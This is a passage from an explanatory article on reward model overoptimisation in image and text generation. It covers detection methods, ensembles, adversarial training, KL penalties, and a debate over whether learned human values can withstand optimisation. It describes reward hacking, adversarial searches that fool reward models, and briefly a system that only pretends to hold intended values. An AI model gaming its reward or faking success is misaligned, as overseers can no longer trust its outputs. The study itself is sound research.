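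A search over 1,000 pictures probably won't include a flawed one, and its pick has an expected quality of about 3.2. With 100,000 pictures, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed. The search picks a flawed picture whenever there is one, so the expected quality of its pick falls to about 1.6. With a million pictures, the expected quality is practically zero, while the best picture has a quality of nearly 5. The regret has grown to almost 5, although the average error hasn't changed.

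This is possible because average error weights each picture by how often it occurs, while a search favours the highest-scoring pictures, however rare they are. Aouad and colleagues describe a related theorem by Zhu and colleagues for reward models built as weighted sums of features. As the number of comparisons grows, the fitted reward converges to the true one, but a model trained to maximise the fitted reward can still fail. Training on a cautious version of the reward, lowered where the data leave it uncertain, succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant outputs well enough. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* likewise finds that the results of best-of-n selection with an imperfect reward model depend on how well the original language model covers good answers.

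Accuracy on familiar data can also hide differences between kinds of text reward model. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary reward models with the rewards implied by language models trained through direct preference optimisation. On familiar data, neither kind was reliably more accurate. On unfamiliar data, the ordinary reward models were more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons, with an average advantage of 3% and a maximum of 7%.

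The researchers then used each kind of reward to label new answers for two further rounds of training. Both improved the language model, which had originally beaten GPT-4's answers 5.9% of the time. Its win rate rose to 13.9% with the ordinary reward model's labels and 11.1% with the implied reward's labels.

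## Methods that limit the divergence

Predicted and intended reward diverge when the reward model overrates some outputs and the search can reach them. Developers can correct the reward model so that fewer bad outputs score high, or restrict the search to outputs that the reward model scores accurately. Many systems do both.

### Comparing the prompt with near misses

A reward model may give a high score for "two lighthouses at dusk" to a picture that shows only one lighthouse. TextNorm, which Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Confidence-Aware Reward Optimization for Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Models*, looks for this error by scoring the same picture against other prompts as well. A language model or a simple rule writes prompts that resemble the true one but mean something different, such as "one lighthouse at dusk". Write r(x, y) for the score of picture y with prompt x, x₀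 for the true prompt, and x₁ to xₘ for the near misses. The new score is

exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) / (exp(r(x₀, y)/τ) + exp(r(x₁, y)/τ) + … + exp(r(xₘ, y)/τ))

The result lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller τ makes it react more sharply to differences between prompts.

With τ = 0.2, suppose picture A scores 1.0 with the true prompt and 0.8 and 0.2 with the other two. Its new score is 0.72. Picture B scores 1.2 with the true prompt, 1.2 with "one lighthouse at dusk" and 0.4 with the third prompt, so its new score is 0.50. B had the higher original score, but its new score is lower because the reward model scored it equally with two of the prompts.

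Kim and colleagues tested the method on 27,500 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 50 for each of 550 prompts. Three annotators judged whether each picture matched its prompt, and a majority said yes for about 42% of them. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that a matching picture scores higher than a non-matching one for the same prompt (guessing would give 0.5).

| Prompts | ImageReward | PickScore | TextNorm |
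|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, such as "three deer" | 0.657 | 0.731 | 0.807 |
| Two different objects | 0.774 | 0.785 | 0.844 |
| Mixed prompts from other collections | 0.761 | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Near misses account for only part of the improvement in the last column, because this version of TextNorm also combines ImageReward with PickScore. PickScore alone averaged 0.764 over all prompts. Near misses raised that to 0.780, and adding ImageReward raised it to 0.822. Using random prompts instead of near misses gave 0.641. The researchers also tuned τ on the same benchmark, though only lightly.

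Kim and colleagues then trained Stable Diffusion on their new score, TextNorm, and asked people to compare the results with those from ImageReward and PickScore. When they trained the generator on its own best pictures, TextNorm won about twice as many comparisons as the other scores on how well the picture matched the prompt, with similar image quality. Reinforcement learning improved the match even more but lowered image quality. They suspect this happened because the benchmark's annotators had judged mainly the match.

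The formula suggests another cause. If a picture's score rises by the same amount for every prompt, the top and bottom of the fraction grow by the same factor and the TextNorm score doesn't change. TextNorm therefore cancels any error that is the same for every prompt, such as a bonus for grain. But it also cancels a deserved bonus for sharp focus or good lighting, so a generator trained on it gets little reward for preserving them. An optimiser can also still search for a pattern that raises the score for the prompt with two lighthouses but not for the prompt with one.

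### Ensembles and a penalty for disagreement

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five text reward models on the same comparisons. All five started from the same pretrained language model and differed only in the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. The researchers combined the scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or computing

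average score − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets the penalty for disagreement.

Suppose a bad answer deserves −1. Four reward models give it −1 and the fifth gives it 9. The average is 1, which looks good. The lowest score is −1. The variance is 16, so with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is 1 − 0.5 × 16 = −7. Using either the lowest score or the penalised score would keep a search away from this answer.

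The researchers tested the rules with a gold model of 7 billion weights. In some runs they flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement between people. When they searched among up to 12,500 answers per prompt, they found no overoptimisation with the two cautious rules, the lowest score and the penalised score. The plain average led to overoptimisation when they flipped labels. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it.

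Now suppose all five models have learned the same error and give the bad answer 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8. The average is 2.0, the lowest score is 1.8, and the penalty is only 0.01, so the ensemble does not flag the answer as suspicious. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) cites a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles work better when each member is pretrained separately from a different random seed. Separate pretraining should remove some shared errors, but not those the models learn from the comparisons themselves, such as a preference for longer answers.

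Pretraining each ensemble member separately also takes a lot of computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out that even ensembles whose members share their pretraining need extra memory and computation.

Disagreement between reward models is also a poor guide to quality among ordinary outputs. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, compared the disagreement between two reward models with a gold model's scores. The correlation was −0.05 for a language model's usual answers and −0.70 for answers from a search designed to make the two models disagree. A penalty for disagreement may therefore help against extreme outputs while adding noise to the ranking of normal ones.

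### The Arena reward model

Training on more human votes is another way to correct the scores. Arena runs a website where people compare outputs from two models without knowing which model made each. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million of these votes, compared with HPSv3's 1.17 million pairs. The votes covered pictures from more than 100 generators. The researchers also altered every training picture slightly, changing brightness, contrast and saturation by up to 5%, shifting the hue a little, and adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005, or about 1.3 brightness levels.

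The resulting reward model was still not safe to optimise alone. When Ban and colleagues trained the open generator FLUX.2-dev against it, the predicted reward kept rising while picture quality levelled off and then fell. The generator increasingly left out things specified in the prompt. In comparisons judged by the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash, the best of five saved versions beat the original generator 50.7% of the time, which is practically a tie.

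The researchers therefore added two checklists, one for whether the picture contains everything in the prompt and one for unwanted additions, which applies only when the prompt calls for strict adherence. With both checklists, the win rate rose to 64.2%. Ban and colleagues then inspected 205 of this generator's failures and found two recurring faults: unrequested garbled text, and a photographic look where the prompt had specified an illustration.

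They wrote a detector for each fault. Like ArtifactReward, the detectors use a model that reads images and text to answer a question about the picture, but the answer limits the preference score instead of adding a separate one. If a detector finds its fault, the picture's preference score relative to the batch average is capped at 0, so 1.3 becomes 0 and −0.4 stays the same. A picture without the fault gets no bonus, so the generator can't earn reward merely by satisfying the detector.

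The win rate was 63.5% with the veto, but 52.6% when the researchers instead added the detectors' answers to the reward as an ordinary extra term. The generator trained without detectors had reached 64.2%, so the veto brought no overall gain. With the veto, the generator won more often for clean text and less often for style. Averaging the weights of the two trained generators gave a win rate of 66.0%.

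Human votes support the complete recipe, which raised FLUX.2-dev from about 1,133 to 1,202 points on Arena's public leaderboard, each with a margin of error of 13 or 14 points. The 69-point gap means people would choose the trained version about 60% of the time. The voters use the same site that supplied the training votes, so the result may not carry over to people with different tastes. A more basic limit is that developers can write a detector only for a fault they have already seen.

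Training the reward model on more votes raised the win rate modestly. With the two checklists but no detectors, the win rate was 53.7% with about 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with 5.6 million. This resembles the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found for text, although each figure comes from a single run and the middle two are too close to tell apart.

### Random noise is a weak test

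Both pictures in every Arena training pair have Gaussian noise, so the comparisons still contain no information about how static should affect the score. At most, the reward model learns from the noise to ignore very faint static.

Training on noisy inputs probably does little against a search either. In the earlier linear score, with 150,528 weights of size 0.001, noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 typically moves the score by about 0.002, whereas a pattern of the same strength chosen to raise the score moves it by 0.75. A change of 0.002 would barely affect the training loss, so training would do almost nothing to shrink the weights that the chosen pattern uses. Real reward models aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues similarly found that a digit network still misclassified most adversarial examples after training on noisy inputs.

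A text reward model can appear robust when tested with a weak search for flawed answers, yet fail under a stronger one. Bukharin and colleagues attacked one by replacing words in ordinary answers with synonyms, making dozens of versions per prompt and keeping those whose scores rose most. They counted an attack as a strict success if the reward model scored the answer above average and a gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Synonym replacement never met this standard, but a language model trained to find such answers met it on 93% of the training prompts and all of the test prompts.

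### Training on the results of a search

Bukharin and colleagues use this attack to repair the reward model. They train an attacking language model with reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly. Its reward is

R₁ − λ × R₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is about 10. The formula applies only when R₁ is above the target's average for ordinary answers to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward.

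Human annotators confirmed most of the errors the attacker found in three leading reward models. They agreed that the attacker's answer was worse in 100% of the pairs they judged for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for a Nemotron reward model with 70 billion weights, and 79% for one with 340 billion. The Skywork model could give high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron model to answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation.

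To correct such errors, the researchers paired each answer produced by their attack with an ordinary one and labelled the ordinary answer as the winner, without asking a person. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the human comparisons and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked.

Language models trained against the repaired reward model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best performance improved only slightly, so the method mainly delays overoptimisation. It also takes about three times as much computation, 672 GPU-hours instead of 224.

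The experiment compared the searched examples with RRM, an earlier method that adds pairs in which the losing answer comes from a different prompt chosen at random. RRM did well, but training was much less stable than with the searched examples. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs of searched examples made the results worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers resemble one another.

The accuracy of the automatic labels depends on the second reward model. If both models overrate an answer, the attack does not target it and the error remains. If the target is right and the second model is wrong, the repair trains an error into the target. The 79% figure suggests that as many as a fifth of the labels could be doubtful for some reward models.

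### Rewards that change during training

A reward model repaired before training can still go out of date as the generator changes. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept updating the reward model during training. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 against PickScore and had a newer generator, Qwen-Image, make eight reference pictures for each prompt. Whenever Stable Diffusion's pictures scored higher on average than the references, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references higher and the current pictures lower.

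The average PickScore rose from 21.70 to 22.78, almost the same as the 22.82 from ordinary Flow-GRPO training, which keeps the PickScore model fixed. Expert raters preferred the quality of the resulting pictures to that of the Flow-GRPO pictures 70% of the time. Compared with the original generator's pictures, raters preferred the aesthetics of the new ones 72.6% of the time but found their image quality worse. Mao and colleagues conclude that some of PickScore's bias remains.

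The updated reward also partly measures how closely a picture resembles the reference pictures from Qwen-Image, including any faults and habits of style. In another experiment, the researchers replaced PickScore with a scoring layer on DINO, a general image-recognition network, and used anime pictures as references, which led Stable Diffusion to produce anime.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) raises the broader objection that a generator and its evaluator can adapt to each other until they share blind spots. In Mao and colleagues' method, the updates correct only faults that distinguish the generator's pictures from the references, so retraining does not penalise a fault that appears in both.

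ReQueST, a method by Reddy and colleagues, uses a learned model of an environment to generate hypothetical behaviour, which a person rewards or penalises before any agent acts in the real environment. The method selects behaviour with very high or low predicted reward, behaviour on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees, and behaviour unlike anything generated so far. The high-reward examples are especially useful because a person's feedback on them can reveal an error that every model in the ensemble shares.

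Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task and a car-racing game, using simulated users. The equivalent for image reward models would be to search over pixels or noise for pictures the reward model scores highly, show people those pictures beside ordinary ones, and add their choices to the training data. People can easily reject static or a portrait with three arms, but they would need far longer to notice a faint texture and might miss a change that shows up only when hundreds of pictures are compared.

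### Staying close to the original

A KL penalty makes it harder for the generator to reach the reward model's errors but does not correct them. With a single reward model and flipped labels, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty weight β of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, which noticeably lowered the final reference reward. When they used the lowest score from an ensemble, or penalised disagreement within it, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely lowered the reward.

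A KL penalty can block improvements as well as errors, because KL divergence measures how much the generator's output frequencies change, whether or not the change is an improvement. Suppose the original generator makes one exceptionally good lighthouse picture in a million. Training it to make such pictures half the time gives a divergence of about 6.2. With β at 0.2, the penalty is 1.24, so the change is worthwhile only if these pictures score at least 2.5 higher than ordinary ones. With β at 0.01, a difference of 0.12 is enough. The same thresholds apply to a bad picture that the reward model overrates, so a penalty strong enough to block that error also blocks an equally rare improvement with the same gain in score.

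Mao and colleagues found this drawback in image generation. When they added a KL penalty to Flow-GRPO, the average PickScore rose by only 0.14, compared with 1.12 without the penalty, and they judged the images worse than those from their own method. They report that a large penalty holds back training and a small one fails to prevent reward hacking. Their table shows only one penalised run, so it doesn't rule out a better penalty size between those extremes.

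### Stopping early

Early stopping also keeps the generator near its starting point, and it saves computation. It is hard to know when to stop, because the predicted reward usually keeps rising after the intended reward has started to fall. Kim and colleagues stopped when the number of pictures that scored higher than the original generator's first reached its maximum. They used the same reward model for training and for this decision, so the rule can't detect a fault that the reward model overrates.

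Ban and colleagues used Gemini as an outside judge to compare five saved versions with the original generator, and kept the best. Gemini can make errors too, and picking the winner of five favours versions it happens to overrate. For the generator trained on the Arena reward model alone, the chosen version's win rate was 41.7% with GPT-5.4 as a second judge, nine points lower than with Gemini.

Early stopping also fails when no version produced during training is better than the original. Ban and colleagues trained another generator, Ideogram 4, on the Arena reward model and a score for correctly written text, without the checklists. The best of the five versions won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original, so the sensible choice was to keep the original. For ImageReward or HPS v2, the right stopping point would depend on the generator and the prompts, so developers would have to measure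 it again whenever either changed, preferably with human votes.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Developers could also let the search continue and discard outputs on which the reward model is unreliable. This requires a way to recognise out-of-distribution inputs. Pikus and colleagues adapted one from image classification, called the energy score. For two answers with rewards r₀ and r₁, it is

−ln(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁))

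and a high value is meant to indicate that the answers are unfamiliar. In their tests on randomly scrambled text, the detector worked better as the scrambling got heavier, and better for scrambled answers than for scrambled prompts. Among answers, it was therefore weakest on the lightly scrambled ones, on which the reward model was most overconfident.

The formula makes the detector unsuitable for optimised inputs, because raising an answer's reward lowers the energy score, and the detector treats a lower score as a sign of familiarity. Two ordinary answers with rewards of 0.5 and 0 have an energy score of about −1.0. Two scrambled answers with rewards of −3 and −4 have a score of 2.7, so the detector correctly marks them as unfamiliar. But if a search exploits an error to raise the first ordinary answer's reward from 0.5 to 6, the score falls to −6.0, and the detector rates the pair as more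 familiar than before.

The energy score also shifts with the arbitrary constant in a reward model's scores, so its values may not be comparable between prompts.

A detector for optimised inputs needs information that the search isn't already distorting. Disagreement between reward models can provide some, as long as the models don't share the same error. The regulariser on starting noise uses fixed statistical tests that don't involve the reward model, but it doesn't measure whether the score of an image made from ordinary noise is accurate.

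## The dispute over optimised faces and learned human values

Since 2022, writers on AI risk have argued about whether a machine could learn human values as well as networks learn human faces. The argument depends on the difference between learning from ordinary examples and searching for the highest score, so the experiments on pixels, starting noise and trained generators are relevant to parts of it.

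### Faces that keep their noses

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2009 that human value is fragile. If a machine's goals included everything people care about except avoiding boredom, it might prefer a future that repeats one perfect moment forever.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that this shows only what happens when someone removes a whole component. A face without a nose looks wrong too, but networks trained on photographs don't leave out noses. She shows eight generated faces, not hand-picked, from a website where almost none look malformed, although she once saw one made of neon green goo. A person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but machine learning doesn't need anyone to write the list.

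Grace calls the distance between the intended values and the learned ones d, and argues that d need not be zero. People's values differ, and the same person might reach different values by reflecting differently. If people also learn values largely from examples, a machine trained on more data might end up closer to the target than people are to each other. Her main exception is a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the intended values, where d could be any size.

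### The most face-like picture

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied on Twitter that he would be impressed when the picture a model supposedly finds most face-like looked human. His implied argument is that a system trying to get as much as possible of something chooses the outcome it scores highest. That outcome may not be a good future, just as the picture a model scores highest as a face may not be a face.

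Bill Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, and using what they learned as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such machines might fill space with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard answered in 2006 that a recogniser more accurate than people would not be fooled by them. But the two-spheres experiment showed that accuracy on ordinary cases doesn't rule out being fooled.

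Nobody in the exchange ran Soares's test on a network trained on faces. The closest evidence comes from CLIP, where plain pixel search produced an adversarial pattern and the layered search in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* produced recognisable pictures. Both searches probably missed CLIP's true maximum, so Soares's exact claim remains untested.

### Sampling and maximising

Several commenters objected that image generators don't maximise anything when they make a picture. A face generator samples from a distribution that resembles its training pictures, so it often produces common kinds of face and rarely produces strange ones. More computing power may make the samples more realistic, but it doesn't push them towards an extreme of "faceness".

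Soares's defenders pointed out that the faces Grace linked to came from a generative adversarial network. This method trains a generator alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. They expected that searching for the picture the discriminator scores highest would produce something inhuman. That is quite possible, but nobody makes portraits this way.

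Another commenter took "most face-like" to mean the most probable point in the generator's random input, which is all zeros. One such network, StyleGAN2-ADA, produced a normal face from this input. The commenter expected diffusion models to behave the same way, but when Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 all-zero starting noise, the image showed nothing recognisable.

The most probable output is not the best one. A further reply noted that a language model's most probable essay might be a single word, or one word repeated if longer essays get no penalty. Someone who wants a good essay therefore needs a way to judge quality, and errors in that judgement matter.

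One defence of Grace avoids this problem by narrowing her claim. She said that learned models of faces leave out nothing important, not that a discriminator could withstand a search for its mistakes. A network can leave out nothing important and still fail under such a search. The dispute is then over whether an AI system would need a score that can withstand one.

### Doing better than the examples

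The best argument that it would need one starts from the fact that samples resemble the training examples. That is fine for portraits, because good portraits are common. But people may want an AI system to find a cure or a design better than anything in its training data. Ordinary samples will rarely contain one, so the system has to search for it and recognise it when it appears.

Developers can combine the two approaches by using a score to guide a generator and a penalty to keep its output typical. One commenter accepted that this works for faces, but predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of picture except faces would produce distorted faces or none when guided by a face classifier. No one in the exchange reported testing this, but KL penalties give some reason to expect it, because they penalise a rare improvement as much as an equally rare error.

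A commenter on the other side suggested planning with a diffusion model of plausible futures, guided by a learned measure of how good each future is. The commenter reported that in existing planners of this kind, stronger guidance gives plans that score higher but are less realistic. Retraining the model on its own results could gradually make new kinds of plan typical. This might work, but only if the measure of goodness also stayed accurate as the plans changed.

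The image experiments support a middle position. Human votes for the pictures ImageReward selected from 64 candidates show that a modest search can beat typical samples while avoiding the worst errors. But these were familiar kinds of pictures, such as lighthouses, so the result provides little evidence about outputs unlike any that people have judged.

Another objection concerns reinforcement learning systems that train an actor to choose actions alongside a critic that estimates how good those actions are. If people stop supplying labels, the critic stops improving while the actor keeps changing and may begin to exploit the critic's mistakes. The Atari agents trained on frozen reward models did this. Continued labelling can help, but only where people judge the new behaviour correctly.

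One of Soares's defenders argued that a problem would remain even with an unlimited supply of careful human labellers, because an outcome can look good without being good. As tasks get harder, it also gets harder to ensure that faking success isn't easier than succeeding.

### How small is a small error?

Grace asks for a concrete example of values that are close enough to human values for training to produce them, but that would be disastrous if a powerful system acted on them. Whether such values exist depends partly on how we measure d, the distance between learned and human values.

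Suppose every possible outcome has a true value q and a learned score r, and the two never differ by more than d. If a system picks the outcome with the highest score, the true value of its pick is at most 2d below that of the best outcome. This is because the pick scores at least as high as the best outcome, and r can be at most d too high for the pick and at most d too low for the best outcome. With d = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1.

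Training gives no such guarantee. It lowers the average error on examples like those in the data, and that average can be tiny even when a few errors are enormous, as in the earlier example of one flawed picture in 100,000. A critic of Grace could therefore say that the catastrophic difference looks slight only because we average it over ordinary cases.

Grace's defenders have a good answer if the system never searches that widely. Most people might also do something terrible if they followed their values in some bizarre situation, but they rarely encounter such situations and don't look for them.

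### Can training remove the errors?

In *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis accepts Grace's point about missing components and adds that language models put English adjectives in the right order even though nobody programmed the rule. But he thinks a function that judges ordinary actions correctly almost every time may still be unsafe as the target of an enormous search, so it matters a lot whether developers can make learned functions robust.

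He illustrates the disagreement with an exchange from 2018. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "squiggles", odd errors that a powerful intelligence could find, and doubted that more computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human preferences, thought that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both.

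Adversarial training, in the form developed by Madry and colleagues, chooses the network's weights to minimise the average of

the largest loss(x + δ, y) over all changes δ no larger than ε

where x is a training picture and y its correct label. For each picture, the program searches for the most damaging small change, then trains the network to give the right answer anyway.

When Madry and colleagues attacked a digit classifier trained this way, its accuracy held up until the changes reached a size of about 4, enough to turn 16 of a digit's 784 pixels from black to white. At that size, the attack made changes that people could understand, such as removing part of a 9's loop to make a 7 or a 4. Some artefacts remained, and the researchers warn that other kinds of attack can still succeed.

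Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo went further with photographs. They trained classifiers to withstand changes of size 1, 3 or 10, then attacked them with changes of up to 30. Two different photographs typically differ by about 130. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour picture, a change of 30 shifts each value by about 20 brightness levels. The attacks also changed what people reported seeing in pictures shown for up to 0.8 seconds, whereas random changes of the same size had no effect.

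Davis takes this as a sign that Christiano may be right, and it is good evidence that training can make a network's mistakes more like people's. But these tests limit the search to images close to a real photograph, while an agent choosing a plan has no such limit. In Bukharin and colleagues' text experiments, training on examples found by search mainly delayed overoptimisation.

In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai raised a problem with extending adversarial training to human values. The method needs a description of the allowed attacks and a correct label for each result. A photograph's original label usually still applies after small changes, but someone would have to make a new judgement about an unfamiliar future, and human judgement may itself be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

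Wei Dai also suspected that networks rely too much on fine detail, which would give them a different inductive bias from people. Another commenter replied that this reliance weakens as networks grow. Researchers test for it with pictures in which shape suggests one object and texture another. People choose the object suggested by shape 96% of the time, and a vision network with 22 billion weights did so 87% of the time, a record when its developers reported it. Wei Dai asked whether size alone had caused the improvement or whether developers had also changed the training to achieve it, and the discussion didn't settle this. A reward model that relied more on shape might be harder to fool with grain. It could still favour unrequested people or cartoons, because these are errors of preference, which a network can make even when it correctly recognises what is in the picture.

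### Agents that do not maximise a grader

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that developers need not build capable agents to maximise the output of a grader, a part of the system that scores the agent's plans. An agent that does maximise this output has an incentive to exploit its grader's errors by choosing plans that the grader badly overrates.

Suppose an assistant has to choose a birthday present using a grader that scores each option. One design searches every possible purchase for the highest score, and may settle on something absurd that exploits an error in the grader. Another design generates four presents the person would probably like and uses the grader only to choose between them. The second design can work well even with a grader that would fail under a wide search.

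In a related argument, Grace imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as which way to move in the hallway. It would usually tidy the house, but would not tend to look for strange new ways of doing so. She argues that if systems closer to pure maximisers cause trouble, buyers will prefer systems that are less like maximisers, much as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

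Soares answered that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but won't matter. The strongest version of this reply is that the most useful systems will find solutions nobody planned for. A system that can find a cure by an unexpected route could use the same ability to get a high score.

Trained image generators provide evidence for both sides. A finished generator makes pictures without using the reward model, so it isn't searching for the reward model's errors. That fits Turner's view that a grader can shape a system without becoming its goal. But training was a search for high scores, and some generators kept producing the grain, stripes or unrequested people that had raised their scores, even after the reward model was no longer in use.

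### From pictures to values

Most of the disputed premises are empirical, but the image experiments test only some of them.

| Premise | Evidence from images |
|---|---|
| Networks can learn a complicated human concept from examples | Strong for ordinary pictures |
| A hard search finds outputs that score high and look wrong | Strong for plain pixel search and some trained generators, but dependent on the search method |
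| Keeping outputs typical prevents this | Partial: ordinary starting noise keeps most pictures plausible, but the people in them can still change |
| Training can make a learned score withstand a search | Encouraging for small changes to photographs, untested for unlimited ones |
| Powerful systems will search for the maximum of a learned score | Little, because this depends on how developers build them |
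| A small error in values is acceptable | None, and partly a moral question |

Grace's argument from faces to values assumes that a system which has learned human values will also act on them. One commenter stressed that a capable AI would certainly know what people value but might not care. Others replied that Yudkowsky had described the problem in 2008 as one of communicating categories such as "good" through training examples, so success at learning categories should count as some progress on it. That success matters more if developers can use the learned category to shape the system's goals while they can still change them.

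Soares's argument assumes that errors in a learned measure of value resemble errors in a learned score for pictures, and that a system would search widely enough to reach them. A search over pixels can set each pixel's value freely and try again with almost no effort. A system acting in the world has fewer options and slower feedback, which might keep it away from the strangest errors. But the harm from a bad plan may appear only after someone has carried it out, whereas a person can reject a bad picture at a glance.
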